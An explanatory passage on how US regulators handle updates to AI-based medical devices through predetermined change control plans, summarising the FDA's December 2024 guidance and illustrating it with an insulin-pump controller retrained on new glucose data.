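In regulated industries, each new version may need a new approval, which can make frequent updates impractical. Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical-device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Aviation's draft standard also allows retrained models to return as new versions, but the FDA approves the update procedure in advance.

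The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks

For an insulin-pump controller, a plan might let the manufacturer release a version retrained on new glucose records only if it causes no more episodes of low blood sugar than the old version in a fixed set of tests. Extending the pump to a group of patients outside its approved use would normally require a new application.

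A plan can also include updates that a device installs automatically, so the law doesn't require the controller to stay fixed. But the manufacturer has to specify in advance what may change and how it will test the result, which is difficult for a controller that can change in any direction at every step.
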